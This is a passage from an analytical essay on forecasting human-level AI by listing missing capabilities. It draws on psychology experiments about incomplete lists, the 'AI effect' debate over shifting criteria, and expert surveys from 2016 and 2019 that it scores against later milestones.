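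If a list omits one gap and one route, the mean wait is still shorter than the 40 years the list implies, even if the missing gap blocks both the listed path and the missing route. If the route avoids the gap, the gap adds only about three years, because people will often have taken the route before they reach the gap.

This assumes that such a route exists. If it doesn't, only the unlisted gaps matter. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a route, and no unlisted gaps, should expect a mean wait of about 32 years.

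### How people judge incomplete lists

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on what people do when parts of a list are missing. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. They described the study again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

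Some college students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a pruned tree that lacked three of the named branches. Both groups read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed that the ignition system was missing, for example, should have added its share to "all other problems".

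| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | Share needed to cover the removed branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw a pruned tree gave "other" only about a third of the share it should have had. They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

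The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, gave "other" about half the share it needed. Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment, against 16% for students with the same branches removed. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little. The experiment included only 29 mechanics, and the needed shares came from the answers of people who saw the full tree rather than from garage records. It therefore tests whether people are consistent, not whether they are right about cars.

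*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of such results. It holds that people's judgments of probability depend on how an event is described. For instance, people think it more likely that someone died of natural causes when they consider cancer, heart disease and kidney failure separately. Tversky and Koehler call naming a category's parts "unpacking" it. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

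In 2004 the psychologists Kruger and Evans applied the idea to time. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes how the two asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. One group answered directly, and another first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for. The group that made lists gave longer estimates, and listing the steps of other tasks, such as formatting a document, had the same effect. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, so the longer estimates were also less biased.

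But Kruger and Evans could not tell whether making a list corrects an estimate or just increases it, because people's estimates were too short to begin with. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, in *Bigger Not Better*, separated the two by studying spending, which people underestimate in some situations but not in others. Students who predicted a week's spending without making a list expected to spend $83 and spent $131. Those who first listed their expenses predicted $170 and spent $173. For a weekend, students without lists were only slightly too low, predicting $60 and spending $73, while those with lists predicted $117 and spent $79. Listing raised the estimates in both cases, which made predictions more accurate for the week and less accurate for the weekend.

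Even in the week when the total was so accurate, only about half of the listed purchases happened. The students had left out about as many purchases as they had wrongly included.

Listing doesn't always lengthen an estimate either. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students gave shorter estimates when the instructions mentioned quick steps, such as adding italics, than when they mentioned no steps. Mentioning slow steps, such as inserting phonetic symbols, tended to lengthen the estimates. In other experiments, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance. In an online experiment, Huang (2021) did not find that unpacking a to-do list made people less likely to underestimate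 how long tasks would take.

### What carries over to AI

A forecaster who adds "and there may be other gaps" to a list has probably still not allowed for enough of them. The students' instructions included a similar warning, and it didn't help much. Setting aside a specific amount of time for unnamed gaps, as the forecast behind AI 2027 did, is better. The experiments don't show how much time to set aside, because the share that people failed to add depended on how much of the tree the researchers had removed.

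The effect of listing on the total probably also applies to AI forecasts, so someone who lists eight obstacles to human-level AI will tend to give a later date than someone who answers straight away. The later date is an improvement only if the quick answer was too early. Brooks's 2018 forecast for programming was already far too pessimistic, and a more detailed list of obstacles would probably have made it worse.

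Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Every branch of the car's fault tree was already known, and the mechanics had repaired the missing parts many times, so they failed to think of things they knew. Nobody has built human-level AI, and nobody has thought of some of the obstacles because nobody has encountered them. Any one branch of the fault tree can also stop a car, whereas human-level AI requires closing every necessary gap. The experiments on time used familiar tasks that people could finish alone within hours or days.

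None of these experiments left out a shortcut, so they don't show how well people allow for unlisted routes. Support theory suggests that people will give routes too little weight, because a list of gaps spells out the reasons why human-level AI might not arrive by, say, 2040, but leaves the ways it could arrive as one vague possibility. A forecaster could correct for this by also listing possible routes before choosing a date.

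### Counting what two lists both miss

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch 100 fish from a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, then marked fish make up about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

The capture-recapture method, which estimates the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, could be applied to two lists of gaps, though the lists may not meet its assumptions. If each list has ten gaps and five appear on both, the method estimates 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 gaps in all. The two lists contain 15 different gaps between them, so an estimated five are missing from both.

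This method works for fish because the first catch has little influence on the second. But authors read one another, and Brooks borrowed some of his examples of common sense from Marcus. Borrowing increases the overlap and makes both lists look more complete than they are. If one author copied the other's list exactly, the estimated number of omissions would be zero.

Authors also divide the problem differently. Russell treated language understanding as one item, while Cremer's interviews produced 40 limitations, several of which are parts of understanding language, so anyone comparing the lists has to decide what counts as a match. With two lists of ten, a strict reader who finds two matches would estimate 50 gaps in total, and a lenient reader who finds eight would estimate 12 or 13. The overlap also gives no information about obstacles that neither author could have seen at the time.

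### Obstacles that became prominent late

Before 2020, people paid little attention to three obstacles they now discuss often: AI systems confidently make things up, are unreliable over long stretches of unsupervised work, and do poorly at messy tasks without clear feedback.

Fabrication means stating invented facts as if they were true, like the invented legal precedents Brooks complained about in January 2026. A system that can't write a convincing paragraph can't mislead anyone this way, so the problem could appear only after the language gap had mostly closed. Marcus came closest to naming it in advance when he warned that people can't fully trust deep learning's answers, but that item is broad enough to cover nearly any kind of mistake. Neither Russell nor Brooks listed anything like it. The problem has lasted. Wiblin reports that the AI running the café in Stockholm invented a floor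 plan when it asked the police for permission to put tables outside.

Lists from before 2020 partly covered unreliability over long unsupervised work. Russell's fourth item was planning over long time scales, which involves the same kind of job. But he thought the difficulty was that machines couldn't invent levels of abstraction, whereas the complaint in 2025 was that agents made too many mistakes along the way. A system with an excellent plan can still fail because it makes a mistake while carrying it out.

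Some of this unreliability comes from tasks that a model can never complete. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so even unlimited attempts would raise its success rate only to about 67%. The model could be missing one ability or several that the remaining tasks require, and the word "reliability" doesn't identify them.

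Messy tasks are the hardest gap to find on the old lists. These tasks have vague goals and open-ended options, and their results may take months to appear. Developers now train models heavily on problems that a program can check, and METR and many others have observed that the amount of feedback a task provides is perhaps the best single predictor of how fast AI will improve at it. Russell, Brooks and Marcus did not sort tasks by feedback in their lists. Brundage's 2015 worry about integration is similar, since real jobs combine many abilities, but such jobs can still give quick feedback. Brooks's imaginary hospital planner would have faced a lot of messy work, but the skills he listed for the job, such as programming and simulating people's movements, did not include judging a plan without feedback.

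AI models now do far better on clean work than on messy work. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, uses well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of them. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the original graders were people and the later ones were AI systems, which may have been more generous. AA-Briefcase gives models a month's worth of work in areas such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. Claude Fable 5 fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

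Trials outside the laboratory have gone no better. Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. It handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no strategic planning, and the bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The AI Village project gives models real-world jobs to organise, and the models have raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a park.

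Fabrication and the trouble with messy work both stem largely from the route AI took. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and an invented court case can be as plausible as a real one. Training on checkable answers improves checkable work first. If AI had developed through logic engines, as Russell expected, its late obstacles would probably have been different. Someone who doesn't foresee the route has little chance of listing the obstacles along it, so the two kinds of omission often occur together.

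Lists of missing abilities also leave out other obstacles, such as limited hardware supply. Wiblin expects AI companies to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips and memory by 2030. They could then no longer grow by taking supplies from phones and games, so progress could slow even if no ability proved especially difficult.

Such lists also tend to omit AI that does AI research, which could speed up work on every gap at once. Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. Choosing what to research is harder. Anthropic compared suggestions from its Claude Mythos model with its researchers' decisions, using AI judges that could see how each project had turned out. The judges rated the model's suggestion better 64% of the time in cases picked because the researchers had gone in a wrong direction, but only 20% of the time in cases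 where the researchers thought they had chosen well. A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit the speedup.

### When closing one gap reveals another

These cases support a general objection to listing gaps. People can foresee only the nearest obstacles, so closing each gap reveals more. On this view, the length of a list depends on how far ahead its author can see and is a poor guide to how much work remains.

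The four-gap example can include this effect. Suppose there are *n* listed gaps that close one after another, each taking *w* years on average. Each closed gap reveals *r* new ones, and each new gap takes a fraction *s* of the time that its predecessor took. The total wait is then

T = n × w / (1 − r × s)

as long as *r* × *s* is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, the expected wait is infinite.

With four gaps of ten years each and no new ones, this gives 40 years. If every second gap reveals another of the same size (*r* = 0.5, *s* = 1), the wait is 80 years. If nine out of ten do, it is 400 years. A forecaster looking at the four original items could not tell these cases apart.

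The usual reply is that the new gaps may be smaller than the old ones. If every closed gap reveals exactly one more, and each new gap takes half as long as the one before, the total is again 80 years. When the four original gaps have closed, after 40 years, the list still has four items, so counting them would show no progress, but the expected wait has fallen from 80 years to 40. The wait halves again each time another set of four closes.

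So far the evidence is mixed. Unreliability was a standard reason for dismissing coding agents in October 2025, but by December programmers were handing them sizeable projects. On GDPval, models went from losing most comparisons with professionals to winning nearly all of them in under a year. Those gaps look small. Fabrication seems to be a larger one, because models still do it even though it has been a well-known problem since soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Wiblin says that on messy work models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", which is progress, but a forecaster can't tell from it how much is left.

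One way to settle the question would be to record when somebody first names each gap, attach a test to it and measure how long it takes to close. The record could start with a current list, such as the one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. If gaps named in 2026 close faster than gaps named in 2018 did, that would favour the reply. But spending on AI has grown enormously, and a large gap may close quickly if enough people work on it. An early comparison that used only closed gaps would also make the new ones look smaller than they are, because the slow ones would not have closed yet.

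Measuring how much work each gap prevents AI from doing would be more informative. Researchers could give AI a representative sample of jobs every year and record why it failed. If the list of reasons stayed the same length while the share of failed work fell from 80% to 40% and then to 20%, the remaining gaps would be getting smaller in the sense that matters for human-level AI. The sample would have to include messy jobs, but Wiblin points out that no existing test measures messy and clean work on a comparable scale. Until one does, he would treat it as strong evidence if the shops run by AI began to profit in competition with shops run by people.

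## The AI effect and items that stopped counting

If shops run by AI start to beat shops run by people, somebody will probably say that running a shop never took much intelligence, much as people did about chess. The counting argument's fourth premise is that every item on a list is necessary and that people can recognise when it has closed. If people drop an item whenever a machine closes it, nobody can tell how much of the list is left.

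Researchers use the term "AI effect" for people's habit of counting an ability as a sign of intelligence only until a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, a 1979 history of the field. She wrote that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, critics replied that this wasn't thinking.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said that his original line defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's version is a complaint that once something like speech recognition works, people call it software and the field gets no credit. Tesler's version matters more here, because a list of gaps is supposed to identify what intelligence still requires.

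In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that solving chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to restrict what they meant by "thinking". He didn't say which response would be right, and the definition of the AI effect also leaves that open. People may drop a criterion to protect the belief that machines are nowhere near intelligent, or because they have learned that it never measured what they thought it did.

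### Proofs and requirements

People treat an ability such as chess as either proof of human-level intelligence or a requirement for it. If it is proof, any machine that plays chess well has human-level intelligence, whereas a requirement only rules out machines that can't play.

A list of gaps is a list of requirements for human-level AI. Russell suggested that planning over long periods was necessary for a machine to be as intelligent as a person, but never that it was sufficient. Someone can therefore cross planning off the list and still say, without contradiction, that human-level AI is some way off. They would be changing their mind only if they had offered planning as proof of human-level intelligence. Many accusations of "moving the goalposts" overlook this.

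### What people expected of chess

Some people did think that success at chess would prove a machine intelligent. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were building one of the first chess programs, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They expected it to examine only a few promising moves, as people do, because there were far too many continuations to search them all. That year Newell and Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

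It took 39 years. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.

Hofstadter had made a more specific prediction in 1979, that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, so it might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, though it lost that match. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping your wings.

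After that first match, Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, but that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Deep Blue could not answer questions such as what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program won.

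### Telling a lesson from an excuse

Four questions help to separate people who have learned something about a criterion from people who are protecting a conclusion:

1. What did they say, before the success, that it would show?
2. If the criterion had been sound, what else should have come with the success, and did it?
3. Would their reason for discounting this success discount any success whatever?
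4. Did they admit the earlier mistake and say what would count now?

Hofstadter does well on these. He had said in advance that a world-beating chess program would have general intelligence, and he gave up that clear claim after Deep Blue. By his earlier reasoning, Deep Blue should also have been able to discuss poetry, but it couldn't, and programs that could arrived about 25 years later. His reason for discounting Deep Blue was true of the machine, and he named music and literature as harder cases, so there were still tests that later machines could pass.

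He later put the objection differently, saying in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that Deep Blue's good chess shows nothing about how people play. A psychologist can fairly ask whether a machine shows how people think, but a machine could close every gap on Russell's list without doing so.

Davis said before Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch that such a result would not change his view, so he was not changing his standard afterward. But no chess result could have counted against his view, either.

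The argument in *Time*'s *How Hard Is Chess* does badly on the third question. A person needs a mind to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, people conclude that arithmetic doesn't require one. The essay treats Deep Blue's chess the same way. The same reasoning would apply to diagnosing illness, proving theorems, or writing essays. The essay is about minds, and perhaps ability is poor evidence of one. But the argument doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know what work machines can do, because it would discount all of that work.

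Some arithmetic shows how much a justified revision should change. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new machine has general intelligence, and that if it does, there is a 90% chance that it will play excellent chess. If you also think that a narrow machine would have only a 1% chance of playing so well, then seeing excellent chess should raise your 10% to 91%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

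Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine can play excellent chess, so playing well no longer proves general intelligence. If you now give narrow machines a 50% chance of playing that well, excellent chess raises your 10% estimate that a machine has general intelligence only to 17%. That is still evidence of general intelligence, but much weaker than before. Chess still works as a requirement, because a machine with general intelligence ought to be able to learn the game, so poor chess would lower the 10% to about 2%.

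### The Turing test in 2025

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a person in a typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years the average questioner would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

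Hardly anyone concluded that human-level AI had arrived. The AI effect doesn't explain every critic's response, although the overall reaction looks like a textbook case. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass the test without being intelligent. Philosophers had been making this objection for decades before any machine passed, so Maudlin was not inventing a new standard to keep machines out.

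His argument would also discount any typed answer, however good, so it seems to have the same problem as the *Time* essay. But Maudlin does say what other evidence would matter, namely whether the machine produces its answers in something like the way people do. He would find it much more plausible to infer that an alien was intelligent if it had evolved. This is a consistent position about what intelligence is, but it has little bearing on timelines. A look-up table that did nearly all the cognitive work people do would be human-level AI in the sense that matters for work, and would have closed every cognitive gap on the lists.

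Someone who accepted the Turing test as proof but dropped it after March 2025 needs a better reason than the result itself. One such reason is that people have known since 1966 that it is easy to fool a judge in conversation. That year Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and some of its users came to believe that it understood them.

### Reading about AI, and reading about trees

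The best experimental evidence on the AI effect comes from Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who in 2023 published a survey and four experiments with 5,111 people in all. They ran the experiments before ChatGPT made language models famous.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten were "distinctive" to people, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. The researchers checked this division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the difference was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

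About 800 people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Another experiment examined whether people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

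Santoro and Monin's summary gives the direction of the shift but not its size. The shift could be small, because an experiment with 400 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average reader of the AI article would have given a higher rating than about 58% of the people who read about trees, so the effect could be real without explaining much about any one person's opinion.

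Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but people who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as people who read about trees did. Their "AI Effect" therefore differs from the reaction of the critics McCorduck described, who demoted an ability because a machine had it.

The experiments are also weak evidence about experts. Participants rated what is essential to being human, not what human-level AI requires, and "feeling happy" would be an odd entry on a list of technical gaps. They also gave their ratings right after reading one short article. An AI researcher who revises a criterion after ten years of watching systems fail in new ways may have better reasons than the participants did, or worse ones, since researchers have reputations to protect.

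Experts may also err in the other direction. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) reviews research on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. People do this partly because their own experience is the easiest model to apply to an opaque system, and partly because they want to feel competent in dealing with it. The paper argues that AI experts are open to the same error because they are under strong pressure to seem competent. This argument is inferred from theory rather than measured in experts, but it is a reason not to assume that specialists always set the bar too high.

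### Patel and the *Nature* comment

Patel (2025) defended revising the criteria in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, which it couldn't. He had thought that solving general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Researchers kept solving these problems, but AGI still hadn't arrived. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

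Patel gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Employers value people because they can learn such tasks without a special training pipeline for each.

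His main evidence is the gap between what knowledge workers earn, tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies' revenue, which he put at about four orders of magnitude less. He dismisses the reply that businesses are just slow to adopt new technology, arguing that skilled immigrants find work at once and that a truly human-like model would be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes. Revenue is a useful check because its definition doesn't depend on philosophical argument, but it is a rough one because competition between AI companies can hold prices far below the value of the work.

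Patel also does well on the four questions. He states his old expectation and admits that it was wrong, and his evidence comes from outside the tests that the models had passed. He also keeps the same target while changing his list of obstacles. Understanding and reasoning were not enough to automate most jobs, but they may well have been necessary, so they can stay on the list as closed gaps.

He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will then be saying that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He may be right, but anyone who expects the list to grow whatever happens can't infer much from today's items about when AGI will arrive. His own forecast of a decade or two therefore has to rest partly on something else.

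Two months later, in a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning and linguistics, argued that language models already had general intelligence. They used a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argued that people don't have to be perfect or master every subject to count as intelligent.

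Johnson describes the three levels of evidence the four used. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. The four judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and they did not think the third was necessary.

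They also answered arguments like Patel's. In their view, industry leaders who demand perfect reliability or instant learning are setting a standard for profitability that individual people don't meet. They compared models' tendency to make things up to people's false memories, and argued that models can be intelligent without bodies because Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence.

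Several philosophers on Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the four had defined general intelligence by reference to human tasks and then rejected the demand for a body as biased toward humans. Will Conner thought they had replied far too briefly to the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. Their reply was that an oracle that speaks only when asked a question can still be intelligent.

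The exchange about learning comes closest to the real disagreement. Models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply in their *Nature* comment that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but an employer who needs someone to learn an unfamiliar job by next month would still prefer the faster learner. Chen and colleagues are judging the abilities a system already has, while Patel is judging how readily it acquires new ones.

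Both can be right about the models and still disagree about when human-level AI arrives. It had arrived by early 2026 if the standard is a single person's general competence, as in the *Nature* comment, but it may be ten or twenty years away by Patel's standard. The definition used for the lists here, nearly all the cognitive work people do, is closer to Patel's, and agents that fail most freelance projects don't meet it. Chen and colleagues might reply that nobody could do all of those projects alone, but a forecast about the world's work has to compare machines with the whole workforce.

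### How to lose count in both directions

Suppose a list had ten gaps, and machines have closed six. Sceptics can distort the list's record by striking off those six, and enthusiasts can distort it by treating every remaining doubt as an excuse.

| How someone scores the list | Closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As its author wrote it | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| A sceptic drops four closed items as "never really intelligence" | 2 of 6 | 33% |
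| The sceptic also adds four new gaps | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| An enthusiast dismisses three open items as goalpost-moving | 6 of 7 | 86% |

Nobody in the table has got a fact about AI wrong.

Striking items off a list helps the sceptic less than it seems to. In the example of four insights at ten years each, finding one cuts the remaining wait from 40 years to 30. Deciding that one was never needed cuts it by the same amount, and only adding another ten-year insight would bring it back to 40. If the dropped insight was never needed, the original list was also too long, so the forecast based on it was too late from the start.

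Programming, one of Brooks's seven hard things, is a current example. He later described it as high-impact but narrow. That may be a fair description of what coding assistants do for the economy, but it doesn't change the item's score, because he had listed programming as hard.

Enthusiasts are right to complain that the bar moves, often without anyone announcing it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, noted in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that GPT-4, then the leading model, could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses but still struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote, "How insane, that this is now where we have to place the bar!" Models have since passed that bar too.

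But a new doubt can be correct, as the complaints about invented court cases were. An enthusiast who dismissed them as one more excuse would have missed a gap that is still partly open. The important question is whether a new gap stops machines from doing work, and people can check that without knowing why someone raised it.

The remedy is mostly better record-keeping. A closed item should stay on the original list, marked as closed, even if it needed less intelligence than its author expected. New items should go on a new list with its own date. Authors should also say whether they mean an item as proof of intelligence or only as a requirement for it. Few authors do this unprompted, though people who bet on AI progress have to agree on some of these points before betting.

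## Putting dates on the items: surveys and bets

The counting argument's fifth premise is that forecasters can estimate how fast gaps close. To test it, we need predictions of when machines would gain particular abilities. AI researchers have made such predictions in surveys since 2016, and a few forecasters have bet money on similar lists of abilities.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. The 352 researchers who replied expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years.

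Levermore (2023) scored the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten milestones. By then the experts had expected about nine. The total was almost exactly right, but mostly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

| Median forecast | Reached by February 2023 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible within 5.5 years (8 milestones) | 4, roughly on time | 4, late |
| Feasible later than that (24 milestones) | 6, early | 18, not yet due |

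The cutoff is 5.5 years because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab another year to do the work. The early milestones included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. The late milestones were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. AI had progressed faster than expected at language and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

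Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times as fast, so their general sense of pace over those years was reasonable.

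The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored about 0.21, though that comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the share in advance. Levermore instead shuffled the experts' dates among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The dates therefore contained some information about which milestones would come first, but not much.

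Scorers also disagree about what AI has achieved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted the Atari milestone as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore marked it as unmet three years later. Zhang and colleagues were stricter overall, counting only two of the 2016 milestones as reached by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about four would be reached by then.

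For a few milestones, there is enough evidence to compare the dates directly:

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Mid-2019 |
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | Mid-2019 | Unmet in early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Probably still unmet |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Late 2024 | By early 2023 |
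| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By mid-2026 at the latest |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 |

The laundry verdict is based on Figure's home trials, where robots completed only 56% of chores such as folding towels. The Putnam verdict is inferred from results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI systems earned perfect scores in July 2026. The theorem milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, which is harder to judge than whether it can prove them.

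The experts made their biggest errors on mathematics milestones, which they thought were decades away. Levermore's scoring couldn't reveal this, because in 2023 a forecast of 2050 looked fine as long as the milestone hadn't been reached, and the forecaster got credit for caution. A list with some items dated far in the future will tend to look well calibrated until one of them is achieved early.

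### The bestseller moved and human-level AI did not

Zhang and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2019, with some answers collected in March 2020. Their forecasting analyses include 296 researchers. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 had moved closer. The median date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the Putnam date moved earlier by 29 years. The date for human-level AI went from 2058 to 2060.

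Changes in the questions make this contrast more striking. In 2019 a milestone had to be achieved and made public, not just feasible, which on its own should have made the forecast dates later, but they moved earlier. The forecast date for human-level AI stayed the same even though the definition had become easier to meet. In 2016 machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but in 2019 they had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

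The 25-year shift for the bestseller is uncertain, however. Only 27 people dated it in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.055 on one test and 0.074 on another). Its size also depends on how the answers are combined. Both teams fitted a gamma distribution, the type used in the four-insight example, to each person's answers. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, which put the bestseller in 2049. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the distributions' parameters, which put it in 2059 based on the same 2016 answers. With Grace and colleagues' method, the shift is 15 years instead of 25.

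The Atari forecasts show how little warning researchers can have. The 2019 respondents gave the milestone an even chance of being reached by 2024, but DeepMind announced Agent57 five to six months after they answered.

### Were the experts counting gaps?

Suppose researchers forecast human-level AI by listing what is missing and estimating how long each item will take. Someone who expects slow progress on the items should then expect human-level AI late, and someone who expects fast progress should expect it early. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with a regression:

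log(years to milestone) = a + b × log(years to human-level AI)

The model also allowed for some milestones being harder than others. If the two kinds of forecast moved in proportion, *b* would be 1. The 782 milestone forecasts, from 266 people, gave *b* = 0.067 in one version of the model (p = 0.695) and 0.045 in another (p = 0.785). On the first estimate, people who expected human-level AI to take twice as long expected the milestones to take only about 5% longer. With *p*-values this high, a relationship at least this strong would often turn up by chance even if the two kinds of forecast were unrelated.

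This suggests that most respondents did not get their date for human-level AI by adding up items like these. But the null result doesn't rule out a relationship. The standard error was 0.165, so if one respondent expects twice as long a wait for human-level AI as another, the data are compatible with an average wait for the milestones that is anywhere from 16% shorter to 31% longer. Random variation in people's answers also pulls *b* toward zero. If half of the variation in the dates for human-level AI were noise, a proportional relationship would give a *b* of about 0.5, which the data rule out. If three quarters were noise, *b* would be about 0.25, which is compatible with the data.

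The milestones were also a poor sample of the gaps. One was playing Angry Birds, which is not a plausible obstacle to human-level AI. A respondent could have carefully counted gaps such as long-range planning and common sense, which were not on the questionnaire. And if gaps close in parallel, the date of human-level AI depends only on the slowest one, so the dates for easy items should hardly matter.

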